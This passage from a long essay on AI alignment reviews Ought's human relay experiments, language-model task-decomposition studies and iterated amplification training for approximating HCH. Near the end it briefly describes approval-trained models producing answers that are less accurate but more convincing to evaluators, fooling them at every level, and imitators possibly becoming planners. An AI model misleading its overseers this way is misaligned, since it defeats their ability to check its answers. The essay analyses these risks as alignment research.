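One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and a reader of the whole review could tell, partly because one of them had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters to reply with. In Ought's notation, *S* is the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the whole text. The trouble is that both of these can hold:

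P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 and P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only *q* is then right to believe *S*, and more careful judges wouldn't help.

Context also explained many of the 12 true claims that the judges rejected. One review described a woman who meets a racist at work, gets stuck behind a smoky truck, and has a new book spoiled for her by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence praises the film, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, and an expert can't easily convey that impression in a few short quotations. This shows on a small scale the loss of context that Wei Dai feared in moral judgment, as with the brother who hears only that siblings are dividing an inheritance. Ought thought that larger trees would help. In eight of the 12 cases, however, the experts had also made mistakes in writing the claims or arguments, which better quality control could fix.

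Ought listed several weaknesses in its study. Its employees wrote the claims, knew the study's purpose, and chose claims that suited a two-level argument. Ought picked the rules for combining estimates after seeing the data, so the percentages in the table are probably too favourable. Some judges had seen other steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded people who reported it.

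### Two people who expected failure

John Wentworth considers the relay a predictable failure. A participant told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. According to the participant, one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single ten-minute turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's own account, but Ought also described a problem on which each player quickly built on the previous player's work and the group got the right answer.

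Wentworth recalls asking Christiano in the summer of 2019 about the fallback plan for when Ought's experiments "inevitably fail completely". Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. The relay had ended the previous autumn, so Wentworth was either predicting the result of a later experiment or misremembering the year.

Rohin Shah had also predicted trouble. He estimated that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would to solve the puzzle about cubes, which meant over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. A 45-minute problem seemed more manageable to him, but he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer, much as Wentworth's source later described.

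Yet Shah didn't conclude that HCH was hopeless. He never expected a small number of people with a few minutes each to solve hard problems without additional tricks, such as reusing earlier answers or automating some of the splitting. He thought success on Ought's tasks would have been very encouraging, but the tasks weren't so easy that failure would rule the idea out. He also thought the players could have done much better if they had agreed in advance on how to work together.

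If both of them are right about what to expect, the relay can't do much to settle their disagreement. Suppose a relay like Ought's would fail 99% of the time if the decomposition assumption is false, and 90% of the time if it is true. After a failure, someone who started at 50% confidence that the assumption is false should move to about 52%. A success would have moved them to about 91% confidence that it is true. I made up these numbers, but it follows from Shah's description of Ought's strategy that a success would be stronger evidence than a failure.

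The two positions are still unequal. Shah's explains why the failures prove little, but anyone who wants to rely on HCH also needs successes, and it provides none. The film study comes closest to a success, but its judges were checking arguments that other people had already constructed.

### What a fair test would vary

The most obvious variable to test is the length of a turn, which Shlegeris originally asked about. Researchers could give similar problems to people working alone and to teams with turns of ten minutes, thirty minutes, two hours and a day. If the slowdown shrinks quickly as turns get longer, ten-minute relays are poor evidence of how copies with a day each would perform. Wentworth's reading becomes much more plausible if teams with day-long turns still do badly.

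The teams should also have time to practise and agree on a method, because copies in HCH could do both before starting. A study of trees should compare two, three and four levels, keep the amount each person reads constant, and set the scoring rule in advance.

A single person could solve nearly all of Ought's problems in under two hours. HCH needs a group to answer questions that no member could answer within the time limit, and preferably questions that no member could answer in a year. Researchers could get closer to this by giving people with no training in a subject an hour each to work on a problem that takes an expert a week.

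Even a complete success on such problems would show only that the group was capable. Testing HCH as a definition of considered judgment would require asking questions that depend on people's own values, then comparing the tree's answers with those the same people give after long thought. Ought and its collaborators had collected similar data in an earlier project, in which participants judged the truth of political statements several times, with more time to think each time. But the data had too many problems to be of much use, and even the slowest judgments involved far less than a month of reflection.

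Nobody seems to have run these tests with people. Evans (2020) announced the film study to other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Around 2023, Wei Dai asked in the comments whether this was the last thing Ought had said on the subject. He found the experiments inconclusive, noted that Ought had talked about doing more, and asked what had happened and what it implied for proposals like HCH. His comment had no replies as of September 2025. By then, Ought had moved on to dividing reasoning between language models.

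## Experiments in dividing reasoning between language models

Ought's experiments were slow because people had to do every step. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do a small piece of reasoning in seconds. Each request to the model, or call, starts with no memory of the others, so researchers can treat a thousand calls as a thousand identical workers who each work for a few seconds. This makes it practical to run a large tree, inspect it and run it again.

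Such a tree supports the decomposition assumption less strongly if a researcher divided the task in advance, because someone who understood the whole problem has already done the part that sceptics of HCH consider hardest. In HCH, the copies would have to divide the task themselves.

### Summarizing novels from the bottom up

An early large example came from OpenAI, where Christiano helped to manage the team. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 1,500 words.)

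The researchers supplied the decomposition, a fixed rule for cutting up text. A program divided each book into passages, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups, usually of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group, and so on until a single summary covered the book. For context, the program also showed the model earlier summaries from the same level. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so nobody had to read a whole book. Without this decomposition, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

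Wu and colleagues ran the final test on 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% a 5, but its average rating was well below that of the human summaries. Summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every step end up in the final summary.

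Some of these mistakes came from dividing the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small details throughout a book suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the top-level summary leaves out a major theme of the book.

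HCH has one advantage here because its top copy asks questions instead of just waiting for summaries. After learning that the gardener was the murderer, the top copy could send new copies to find every mention of the gardener. But this works only when somebody knows what to look for. A reader notices growing resentment by reading the book, and a top copy who hasn't noticed it has no reason to ask about it.

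### Pieces that a developer designed

Ought turned from human participants to language models while building Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about academic papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Elicit's developers improved its answers. They ran a simple method on papers for which they already knew the right answers, searched a record of every step for the one that had failed, divided that step further, and tried again.

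One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and asked the model to answer from that. On papers set aside for testing, it correctly said whether there was a placebo 71% of the time and correctly described the placebo in 25% of cases. The final version scored 98% and 65%. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 70% on a second task, about how many participants had followed their assigned treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about natural language processing papers.

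The test of placebo descriptions used only 20 cases, and the number of correct answers rose from 5 to 13. The developers based one part of their method on how they read such papers themselves. It listed the groups in the trial, described each, and checked whether one had received a placebo. The other part asked about every paragraph and combined the answers. When the developers examined the records, they found that the better scores for detecting a placebo came almost entirely from going through the paragraphs, and very little from imitating careful human reasoning.

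A program that only searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94% on the same question, though it described just 10% of the placebos correctly. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right passage in a long paper. A tree can help with that, but the task is more like Cotra's search through neighbourhoods than like working out a new theory. Extra steps could also lower accuracy, which fell from 61% to 54% on one version of the treatment task when the developers added a step to remove redundant paragraphs.

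Even when a question is split well, the answers to the smaller questions still have to be combined. Reppert and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Press and colleagues that when a model had answered every smaller question correctly, it still got the original question wrong about 40% of the time.

### A million moves without an error

The longest successful division of labour is a game. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes

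2^*D* − 1

moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, and then their success rate dropped to zero.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model handled one move. It received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded responses that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. Using gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small and cheap model, the system completed the game without a mistake.

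This kind of voting depends on the calls making different mistakes. In a trial of 10,000 steps, run twice, the model never got the same step wrong both times. In the full game, however, one step needed 18 rounds of votes. Votes were also easy to count because two moves are either the same or different. Arguments about rent control would be harder to vote on, because someone would have to decide which ones counted as the same answer.

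The result is strong evidence for one claim about HCH, that a million workers can continue each other's work even if none of them lasts more than a few seconds, provided that the information each one needs fits in a short message that doesn't grow as the work goes on. Unlike the alchemist's students, the call that makes move 900,000 needs only the current positions of the disks.

The researchers deliberately supplied the steps and the strategy, to separate what they call "execution" from "insight", so the result is not evidence that the workers could have found the method themselves. A short computer program can solve the same puzzle. In this respect the system is a working version of the tree of clerks, whose answers don't depend on who the clerks are.

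Meyerson and colleagues tested a version in which some model calls propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, a task for which people already know a good method. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps, or that would take too much computation to split. Christiano and Wentworth disagree about a very similar question.

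### Letting the model choose the split

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves the splitting to the model. The system stores a long input outside the model and tells the model the input's length and how to access it. The model then writes code to inspect the input, divide it and send any piece to another call. Depending on the settings, that call can also write code and make further calls. The researchers tell the model that it can do all this, but the model decides what to ask. When GPT-5 was at the top, the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the calls below it, so the calls didn't strictly form a tree of copies.

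The most striking results come from a test in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not make model calls, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 with one, two and three levels of calls. Each added level raised the score, whereas Ought's film study had failed to show that deeper arguments were better than shallow ones. However, the test has only 20 questions, and it suits a tree of calls very well, because the calls can label entries separately and a program can then compare the labels.

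Extra levels helped less on other tests. On a related test that depends on individual entries rather than pairs, the scores with one, two and three levels were 56.0, 56.5 and 58.0. On questions about large collections of computer code, a third level lowered the score from 66.0 to 58.0. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 48.0 with one level and 26.0 with two on the test of individual entries. It often wrote code that wouldn't run, and lower-level calls that also had to write code made the same kind of mistake. This fits Christiano's idea of a threshold, since extra levels help only if the workers are reliable enough to use them.

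Zhang and colleagues also tried problems with many interdependent parts. They compared GPT-5.2 working alone, the same model with one level of calls, and that system with hints from the researchers about how to divide the problems. The table shows the percentage each solved.

| Subject | Model alone | Model chooses the split | Researchers give hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
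| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All subjects | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The results varied widely by subject, though the overall figures suggest that recursion succeeded. In chess and logic, the model did very well without hints, perhaps partly because it could write programs to do the work. In mathematics and computer science, it did far worse with helpers than without them. Hints more than reversed this loss, which suggests that the model could solve subproblems but was bad at choosing them.

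These two rows fit poorly with Christiano's assumption that a person who can consult *J* will do at least as well as *J* alone. GPT-5.2 could have passed each problem on whole, but it still lost most of its score in mathematics. A thoughtful adult might notice that the helpers were making things worse and stop using them, but the argument holds only if people do this reliably at every level of the tree.

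The system is less restrictive than weak HCH in one respect, because the model at the top can store intermediate results and return to them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter design, in which each call sees only its own smaller problem and passes back only an answer.

### One long run against many short ones

A tree of model calls usually uses more computation than a single call, so a higher score may show only that more computation helps. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) points out that researchers who test teams of models rarely count everything the coordinating model uses. Testing whether the division itself helps requires giving both methods the same amount of computation.

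*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Agents are language models that can take actions such as searching the web or running a program. Each team had the same maximum number of rounds in total as a single agent. The researchers decided which agents could communicate. In some teams, a coordinating agent then chose how to divide the task. The table shows how the average scores of the worst and best kinds of team compared with a single agent's.

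| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis benefits from covering many sources. A single agent went through its sources one at a time and didn't get far with any of them, while a coordinator could send several agents to different sources at once. Crafting an object in the video game *Minecraft* takes a short sequence of actions, each of which depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall, although only the third agent's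 work was necessary.

The *Minecraft* teams misjudged when to split a task. HCH doesn't require a copy to consult anyone, and Hugh would presumably make the wall himself, but the teams' behavior shows how easily a worker with helpers can invent work for them.

Two of the six comparisons, software repair and computer administration, used only 20 problems each. A round is also a rough unit, since an agent can think for a long or short time within one. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead limited the number of tokens each system could use for thinking. Their questions required several linked facts, such as where the director of a film went to school. In one of their teams, a planning call split the question into ordered steps, a separate call worked on each step and passed its result forward, and a final call combined the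 results.

With four models, a single long call was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest. *PACE* (2026), a later paper that examines these results, gives the differences between the single call and one kind of team, in which two calls debated each other. The debaters were ahead by 7.7 percentage points with 100 tokens of thinking, behind by 1.2 with 500, and behind by 2.3 to 3.5 with budgets from 1,000 to 10,000. The lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence for debate, because neither system had enough tokens to finish its reasoning.

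Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason for the single call's advantage. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single call can see, and *M* the messages that a team passes on. Write I(*Y*; *C*) for the amount that *C* reveals about *Y*. Since the team produces *M* from *C*,

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

Anyone who has *C* could write the messages themselves, so the messages can't contain more information than *C*. In Cotra's example, someone who read and understood all 20,000 reports on neighbourhoods would choose a house at least as well as someone who read only the hundred summaries.

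The inequality is correct, but it concerns information, while HCH is meant to provide thinking. In chess, the position on the board determines whether White can force a win. The lower copies tell the top copy nothing that the board doesn't contain, but nobody could find the answer without their work. Similarly, the house-buyer can't read 20,000 reports in the hour available. The inequality counts against a tree only when one worker could have read and used everything alone.

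Tran and Kiela accept a version of this point, since they expect teams to become competitive when a model uses a long text badly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) turns the idea into a simple condition. A model that works on one long text may get worse as the text grows. Let *A* be the total loss that could be avoided by starting fresh, and let *h* be the loss from handing the work over. In the paper's simplified model, there is some way of splitting that beats a single run only if

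*A* > *h*.

If a model reasons as well after 500 pages as after one, *A* is zero and a single run is always at least as good. The paper concludes that researchers who seemed to disagree about teams had made different assumptions about *A*. This would explain why the best choice can depend on the model as well as the task. In tests of *WybeCoder* (2026), which writes programs and proofs of their correctness, dividing the work into subgoals was better than one continuous run for Gemini-3, but worse for GPT-5 and two versions of Claude.

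People often get better as they go on, which complicates this picture. Someone who has worked on physics for ten years may be tired and forgetful, but the experience usually matters more. A fresh start would throw that experience away, so *A* could be negative for such a person.

Still, a comparison at equal budgets is a harder test than HCH has to pass. HCH doesn't limit the number of copies, so the tree can waste most of its effort and still define the right answer. It matters more whether a tree's results keep improving as the budget grows or level off below those of one long run. The debaters' small, persistent deficit is slightly discouraging, but 10,000 tokens is only about 7,500 words, much too little to stand in for years of reflection.

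### When one call can read a whole book

Much more work now fits into one call. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens in the book experiment, while GPT-5 can take in 272,000, about 130 times as many. An average novel from OpenAI's training set would fit easily in a single call, which would then include all the hints of resentment from different chapters.

A model may not make good use of all the text that fits within its input limit. Zhang and colleagues' test of individual entries used an input of 131,000 tokens, well within GPT-5's limit. GPT-5 scored 44.0 alone and 56.0 with one level of calls. Trees of calls still help, but mainly when the input is very long or almost every line matters.

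Larger calls make the decomposition assumption easier to satisfy. If one call can read and use a whole book, a researcher only has to divide a problem into pieces of that size rather than into ten-minute turns, and many problems won't need dividing at all.

It also makes the assumption harder to test. When one call can finish a task alone, a team's success on the same task is not evidence that decomposition helps. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks. A useful experiment now needs problems that are too hard for the longest single run but whose answers someone can still check.

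Larger calls also conflict with Christiano's aim that a real person could carry out each step. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 13 hours just to read 272,000 tokens. A tree with nodes this large might give much better answers, but it would lose part of HCH's appeal, because a person could no longer do a single node's work in a day.

### From models to people

Language models fit the definition of HCH better than Ought's volunteers did in one way, since calls to the same model are copies of each other, though not of a person. Their training also covers more than any person has learned. GPT-5's training included calculus and general relativity, so its success is little evidence about whether copies of a person who knows neither could discover them one day at a time. To test cousin_it's objection, researchers would need to train a model without any calculus and see whether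 a tree of short calls to it could invent calculus.

The failures generalize to people more easily than the successes do. A person who saw only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* could also mistake a dance for a proposal, just as Ought's judges misunderstood the "rich kids" in a film review. These errors come from missing context, so a very intelligent reader would make them too. But a person might make better choices than GPT-5.2 did in mathematics, because people have had much more practice than language models at deciding what to delegate, although Wentworth would say that they are still bad at it.

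Nearly all these experiments also relied on answers that someone could check. Ought's developers found the faulty step by comparing the result with the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues could write useful hints because they knew how the problems fitted together. If a tree's output were that people in the year 2500 matter half as much as people today, nobody could look up the right answer to find out whether any branch had gone wrong, or which one.

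As with Ought's human experiments, success on these tests shows capability and not considered judgment. But language models could help answer the narrower question of whether dividing a moral problem changes the verdict. Researchers could give one model the whole story of the brother, the sister and the inheritance many times, letting it think at length and recording each answer. They could then give the same story to a tree of short calls to the same model. If the two regularly disagreed, the division would be the likely cause, since the model and the facts would be the same. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the model may give a stock answer about inheritances however the researchers arrange the work.

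## Whether training can reach the tree

A language model isn't a copy of any particular person, so a tree of model calls can't reveal what Hugh would conclude. To build a usable version of HCH, developers would have to train a model to answer as Hugh would, then as Hugh would with helpers, then as Hugh would with helpers who have helpers. The second of Rohin Shah's two questions is whether training can do this.

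### One more level each round

The method needs a person and a sequence of models, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on.

1. Developers train A₀ to answer questions the way the person does alone.
2. The person answers more questions, this time with the help of the newest model, Aₙ.
3. Developers train Aₙ₊₁ to give those answers directly.
4. They return to step 2 with the new model.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger writes Amp(*M*) for a person who answers a question with access to a model *M*. In this notation, step 3 trains Aₙ₊₁ to imitate Amp(Aₙ), which Hubinger calls imitative amplification.

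Suppose training always works perfectly, so that each model answers every question exactly as the system it imitates would. Write T₁ for the person alone and Tₙ₊₁ for the person who can consult Tₙ, so that Tₙ is a tree with n levels. A₀ imitates the person, so it answers as T₁ does. Now suppose Aₙ answers as Tₙ₊₁ does. A person who consults Aₙ gets the same replies as one who consults Tₙ₊₁, so Amp(Aₙ) answers as Tₙ₊₂ does. Aₙ₊₁ imitates Amp(Aₙ), so it does too. By induction, each round adds one level.

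After nine rounds, A₉ would stand in for the ten-level tree that cousin_it asked about, which has 1,111,111,111 copies. Nobody would have to run that tree, since each training example takes one person one day, plus ten calls to a fast model.

Christiano uses the name HCHᴾ for what real, imperfect training produces. If *P* is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is *P*'s prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He stressed that this is totally different from *P*'s prediction of HCH. Predicting HCH would require guessing what perfect copies of Hugh would conclude together. HCHᴾ is easier to build because *P* only has to predict one Hugh at a time, but this Hugh relies on helpers who are also *P*'s predictions. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general. Harth adds that, under the round-by-round definition above, reaching HCHᴾ exactly takes infinitely many rounds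 of training.

### Where the proof breaks

Imitation is attractive because a perfect copy never does anything the person wouldn't do. Christiano's post *Against mimicry* uses a block-stacking robot to show how imitation goes wrong when the copy is imperfect. A person stacks the blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the rest. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, while it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

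The person knocks the pile over 5% of the time but never stacks slowly. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time, even though the developers would want it to stack the blocks slowly.

Amplification makes this problem worse, because a person with helpers is supposed to be better than the model that learns from them. A model that can't follow a long proof might learn to copy its confident conclusion. Christiano considered this a big problem for imitation once the person and their helpers surpass what the model can learn. Wei Dai suggested that the person and helpers could simplify their answers, as a teacher does for a child, and reduce the difficulty whenever the model stops improving.

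The proof also assumes that each model is right about every question, while training covers only some of them. The questions also change from round to round, because a person with better helpers asks them harder questions. Early on, Hugh might ask what happened to rents in one city after a new law. Several rounds later, he might ask which of two studies of rent laws has the more serious flaw. A model trained on the first kind of question may be bad at the second, and Hugh couldn't tell this from its earlier results.

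If Hugh doesn't notice that a helper's reply is wrong, he builds on it, and the next model learns his mistaken answer as if it were correct. In a tree, voting can at least remove slips that copies make independently, but training can build a single slip into the model, and every later call may then repeat it. Yudkowsky doubted in 2018 that small errors would stay small, since an imitation may differ from the original in ways people can't detect. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* lists errors that amplification makes larger among the obstacles that might "totally kill" his approach. Another is that some parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to divide safely.

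### One question in a hundred

Someone also has to keep producing answers for the model to learn from. In an early design, Christiano had a prediction algorithm answer 99% of questions and a person deal with the remaining 1%. The algorithm reads a log, *L*, of earlier questions and answers and predicts what comes next. To answer a question *Q*, the system usually just adds *Q* to the end of the log and returns the prediction:

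*J*(*Q*) = Predict(*L* + *Q*).

One time in a hundred, it runs a training session instead. It picks a random question, the person works on it for a few days with access to *J*, and the question and the person's answer go into the log. If the algorithm predicts perfectly, *J* always returns what the person would write after consulting *J*, which is the condition *J* = R[*J*] that defines considered judgment.

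The 1% can add up, because the person's own questions to *J* may also start training sessions. Let *b* be the number of questions the person asks per session and *E* the expected number of sessions for each question that anyone puts to *J*. Then

*E* = 0.01 × (1 + *bE*), so *E* = 0.01 / (1 − 0.01*b*).

With thirty questions per session, as in the chess example, the person does one session for about every seventy questions. With a hundred questions per session, each session leads to another on average, so the expected workload is infinite. The person's share therefore has to be smaller than 1/*b* to keep the workload finite. Christiano thought similar tricks could reduce the workload further.

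The more serious fault is that the questions are drawn at random from all computer files of up to a gigabyte, and almost all such files are gibberish. An algorithm could be right about 99.999% of them and still be wrong about every question anyone would ask, because sensible questions are too rare to affect its score much. Even when a sensible question comes up, the person may not answer as they normally would, because someone who flips 100,000 coins and gets a meaningful question about scientific method has good reason to think something odd is going on.

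To repair this, Christiano makes the algorithm predict questions as well as answers. Before each entry, the system writes a 0 or a 1 in the log. After a 0, it supplies a question and the algorithm predicts the answer. After a 1, the algorithm predicts the next question. Training sessions take their questions from these predictions, so the algorithm trains on the kinds of question that *J* has to answer. If people who work on housing policy often ask *J* what happened in other cities, the algorithm learns to produce questions about other cities, and its answers can be checked against the person's.

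The repair makes the algorithm partly responsible for choosing the questions it trains on. If it never predicts a certain kind of question, it will never train on that kind. Training also has to keep including the original questions. Copies split large questions into small ones, so a system that trained only on follow-ups to its own follow-ups could soon be training on trivial questions.

### Copying an answer or winning approval

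Christiano also defined a version that replaces imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to get high scores. For a reinforcement learning algorithm *A*, max-HCHᴬ is the output *A* produces when optimizing for the best evaluation from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.

Suppose someone asks whether a new law will lower rents. Hugh, with his helpers, would write two careful pages and conclude with 60% confidence that it will. HCHᴾ tries to write those two pages. Max-HCHᴬ tries to write whatever reply Hugh would rate most highly after consulting his helpers. That reply could be a better analysis than Hugh would have written, or a less accurate one that he finds more convincing.

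Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable as the algorithm inside it, but that HCHᴾ probably couldn't. *Imitation and justification* gives one reason, which is that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem they are working on. For example, the block-stacking robot can't imitate a quick success, but a person rating its attempts will give a slow success a high score, so approval training would teach it to stack the blocks.

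Approval training gains capability but approximates HCH less faithfully. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, but Hubinger points out that perfect approval training leads to a tree in which people alternate with models trained to get their approval, and not even to the answer HCH would rate most highly. Each person evaluates an answer with the help of models that were themselves trained to get good evaluations, so if people are easy to fool, they can be fooled at every level.

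People have proposed several compromises. Hugh could write his own answer and then rate the model's answer by how close it comes to his. Hubinger was sceptical, because Hugh would still read the model's answer before rating it, and it could change his mind about what counts as close. Christiano mentioned a penalty that keeps an approval-trained model from drifting too far from an attempted imitation. William Saunders of Ought wanted to use imitation as much as possible and approval only where necessary. But he worried that many problems can't be solved without searching for the answer that people like best, which brings back the original danger. According to Wei Dai, Christiano and Ought nonetheless moved towards approval, partly because experiments with people are easier when the trees are smaller.

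Imitation may have dangers of its own. According to *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a model that imitates human decisions well has presumably learned something like the planning behind them, and may have become a planner itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and argued that each one fails. Even if they are right, a harmless model can still predict Hugh's conclusions poorly.

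### Five puzzles without a person

In the first experiments, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained models by imitation on five kinds of puzzle. In place of a person, they used a short program that split each puzzle into smaller ones. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), explains that a real person would have introduced complications and that the company planned to involve people later.

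The largest puzzles had 64 items, such as the points in a network. The last column of the table shows how many times the researchers consulted the program during training.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Times consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where is this item after *k* identical shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Linked definitions | What is the value of this variable? | Evaluate the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
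| Groups | What label does this item's group have? | Find an item on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask about the rest | 24,000 |
| Pattern sums | What do the values that match this pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

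For a question about 13 shuffles, the program asks the model where the item is after 6 shuffles, asks where an item in *that* place is after 6 more, and looks up the effect of one last shuffle. At first the model's answers are random and don't help, but the program can work out the result of two or three shuffles from simple look-ups, and the model learns to copy those answers. It can then help with four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

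To avoid consulting the program every time, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the program splits questions and combines the replies. The second model, working with the first, produced nearly all the training examples. If a person replaced the program, the second model would greatly reduce the number of questions that person had to answer. The researchers had to keep updating the second model because the replies it received changed as the first model improved.

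They compared the results with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model sees the correct answers. Amplification was at most modestly slower to learn the tasks and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 consultations in the table. The goal was to match supervised learning with less information.

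That saving would matter a great deal with real people. If each consultation took one person a day, and people worked 250 days a year, each of the five puzzles would have taken between 24 and 96 years of work. A company with a hundred employees could do any one of them within a year. Ten million day-long answers would take 40,000 years of work. Christiano and colleagues warn that realistic tasks would need many more examples than their puzzles did, though they expect that learning to split a question will still take fewer examples than learning to answer it.

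The experiments also show how errors pass between rounds. On the shuffle puzzle, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one level easier, because it needed several of those answers to be right at once. These errors didn't stop the model from learning to answer the harder questions. The researchers also let the amplified system use an average of recent versions of the model, which seemed to make training more stable.

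In the shortest-path puzzle, the program finds the first step of a path by asking the model *the same question again*, comparing the reply with another candidate, often a random neighbouring point, and keeping whichever seems closer to the destination. This is essentially the shortcut that Christiano had earlier called dangerous for a person consulting *J*. Since the question never gets smaller, nothing obvious guarantees that training will settle on the right solution. It did in this case, but the program could directly check whether two points were neighbours, and the candidates were points in a network, which could not win by being persuasive.

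All five results depend on a program that always splits the question correctly, so in this respect the experiment is another tree of clerks. The researchers say it does not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn their messy way of doing so. It supports the narrower claim that, when the splitting is reliable, a model can keep up with a changing training target for several rounds without ever seeing a correct answer to the whole question.

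Training also discards the tree. The finished model answers in one go and may use a completely different method from the one that produced its examples. This can be much more efficient, because the model can treat a problem as a whole instead of solving the pieces separately. But Hugh can ask a tree why it reached its conclusion and read the reply from any branch. If the trained model's answer is that people in the year 2500 matter half as much as his daughters, he may have no branches to read to find out why.

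### Predicting what a person will conclude

A₀ has to imitate a real person's considered answers before any amplification can begin. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares the first rounds of distillation to predicting what people will think after careful work. But these judgments are expensive to collect. If it takes someone five hours to find the mistakes in a recorded lecture, nobody can afford to pay for millions of such evaluations.

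In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to replace most slow judgments with fast ones. People's first impressions are easy to collect and often resemble their later views, so a model might learn from many quick guesses and only a few careful answers.

The participants did two tasks. In one, they estimated whether a quantity was above or below a given number, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a final answer. In the other task, they judged whether statements by politicians and journalists were true. They could search the web and had up to eight minutes in total. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments on the first task and 7,974 on the second.

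They then hid most of the slow judgments from several prediction algorithms and measured the average squared error of the predictions. On the estimation task, the lowest error was 0.098 when the algorithms could learn from all the slow judgments in the training data, and 0.112 when only about 3% of them remained. Always predicting 50% gave 0.138. On the political statements, the corresponding errors were 0.123, 0.127 and 0.137.

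Losing so many slow judgments did surprisingly little harm, which sounds like good news for a cheap A₀. Evans and colleagues didn't interpret it that way, because they found three faults in their data:

- Fast and slow judgments were too similar. Extra time made people more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so a quick guess was already close to the final answer.
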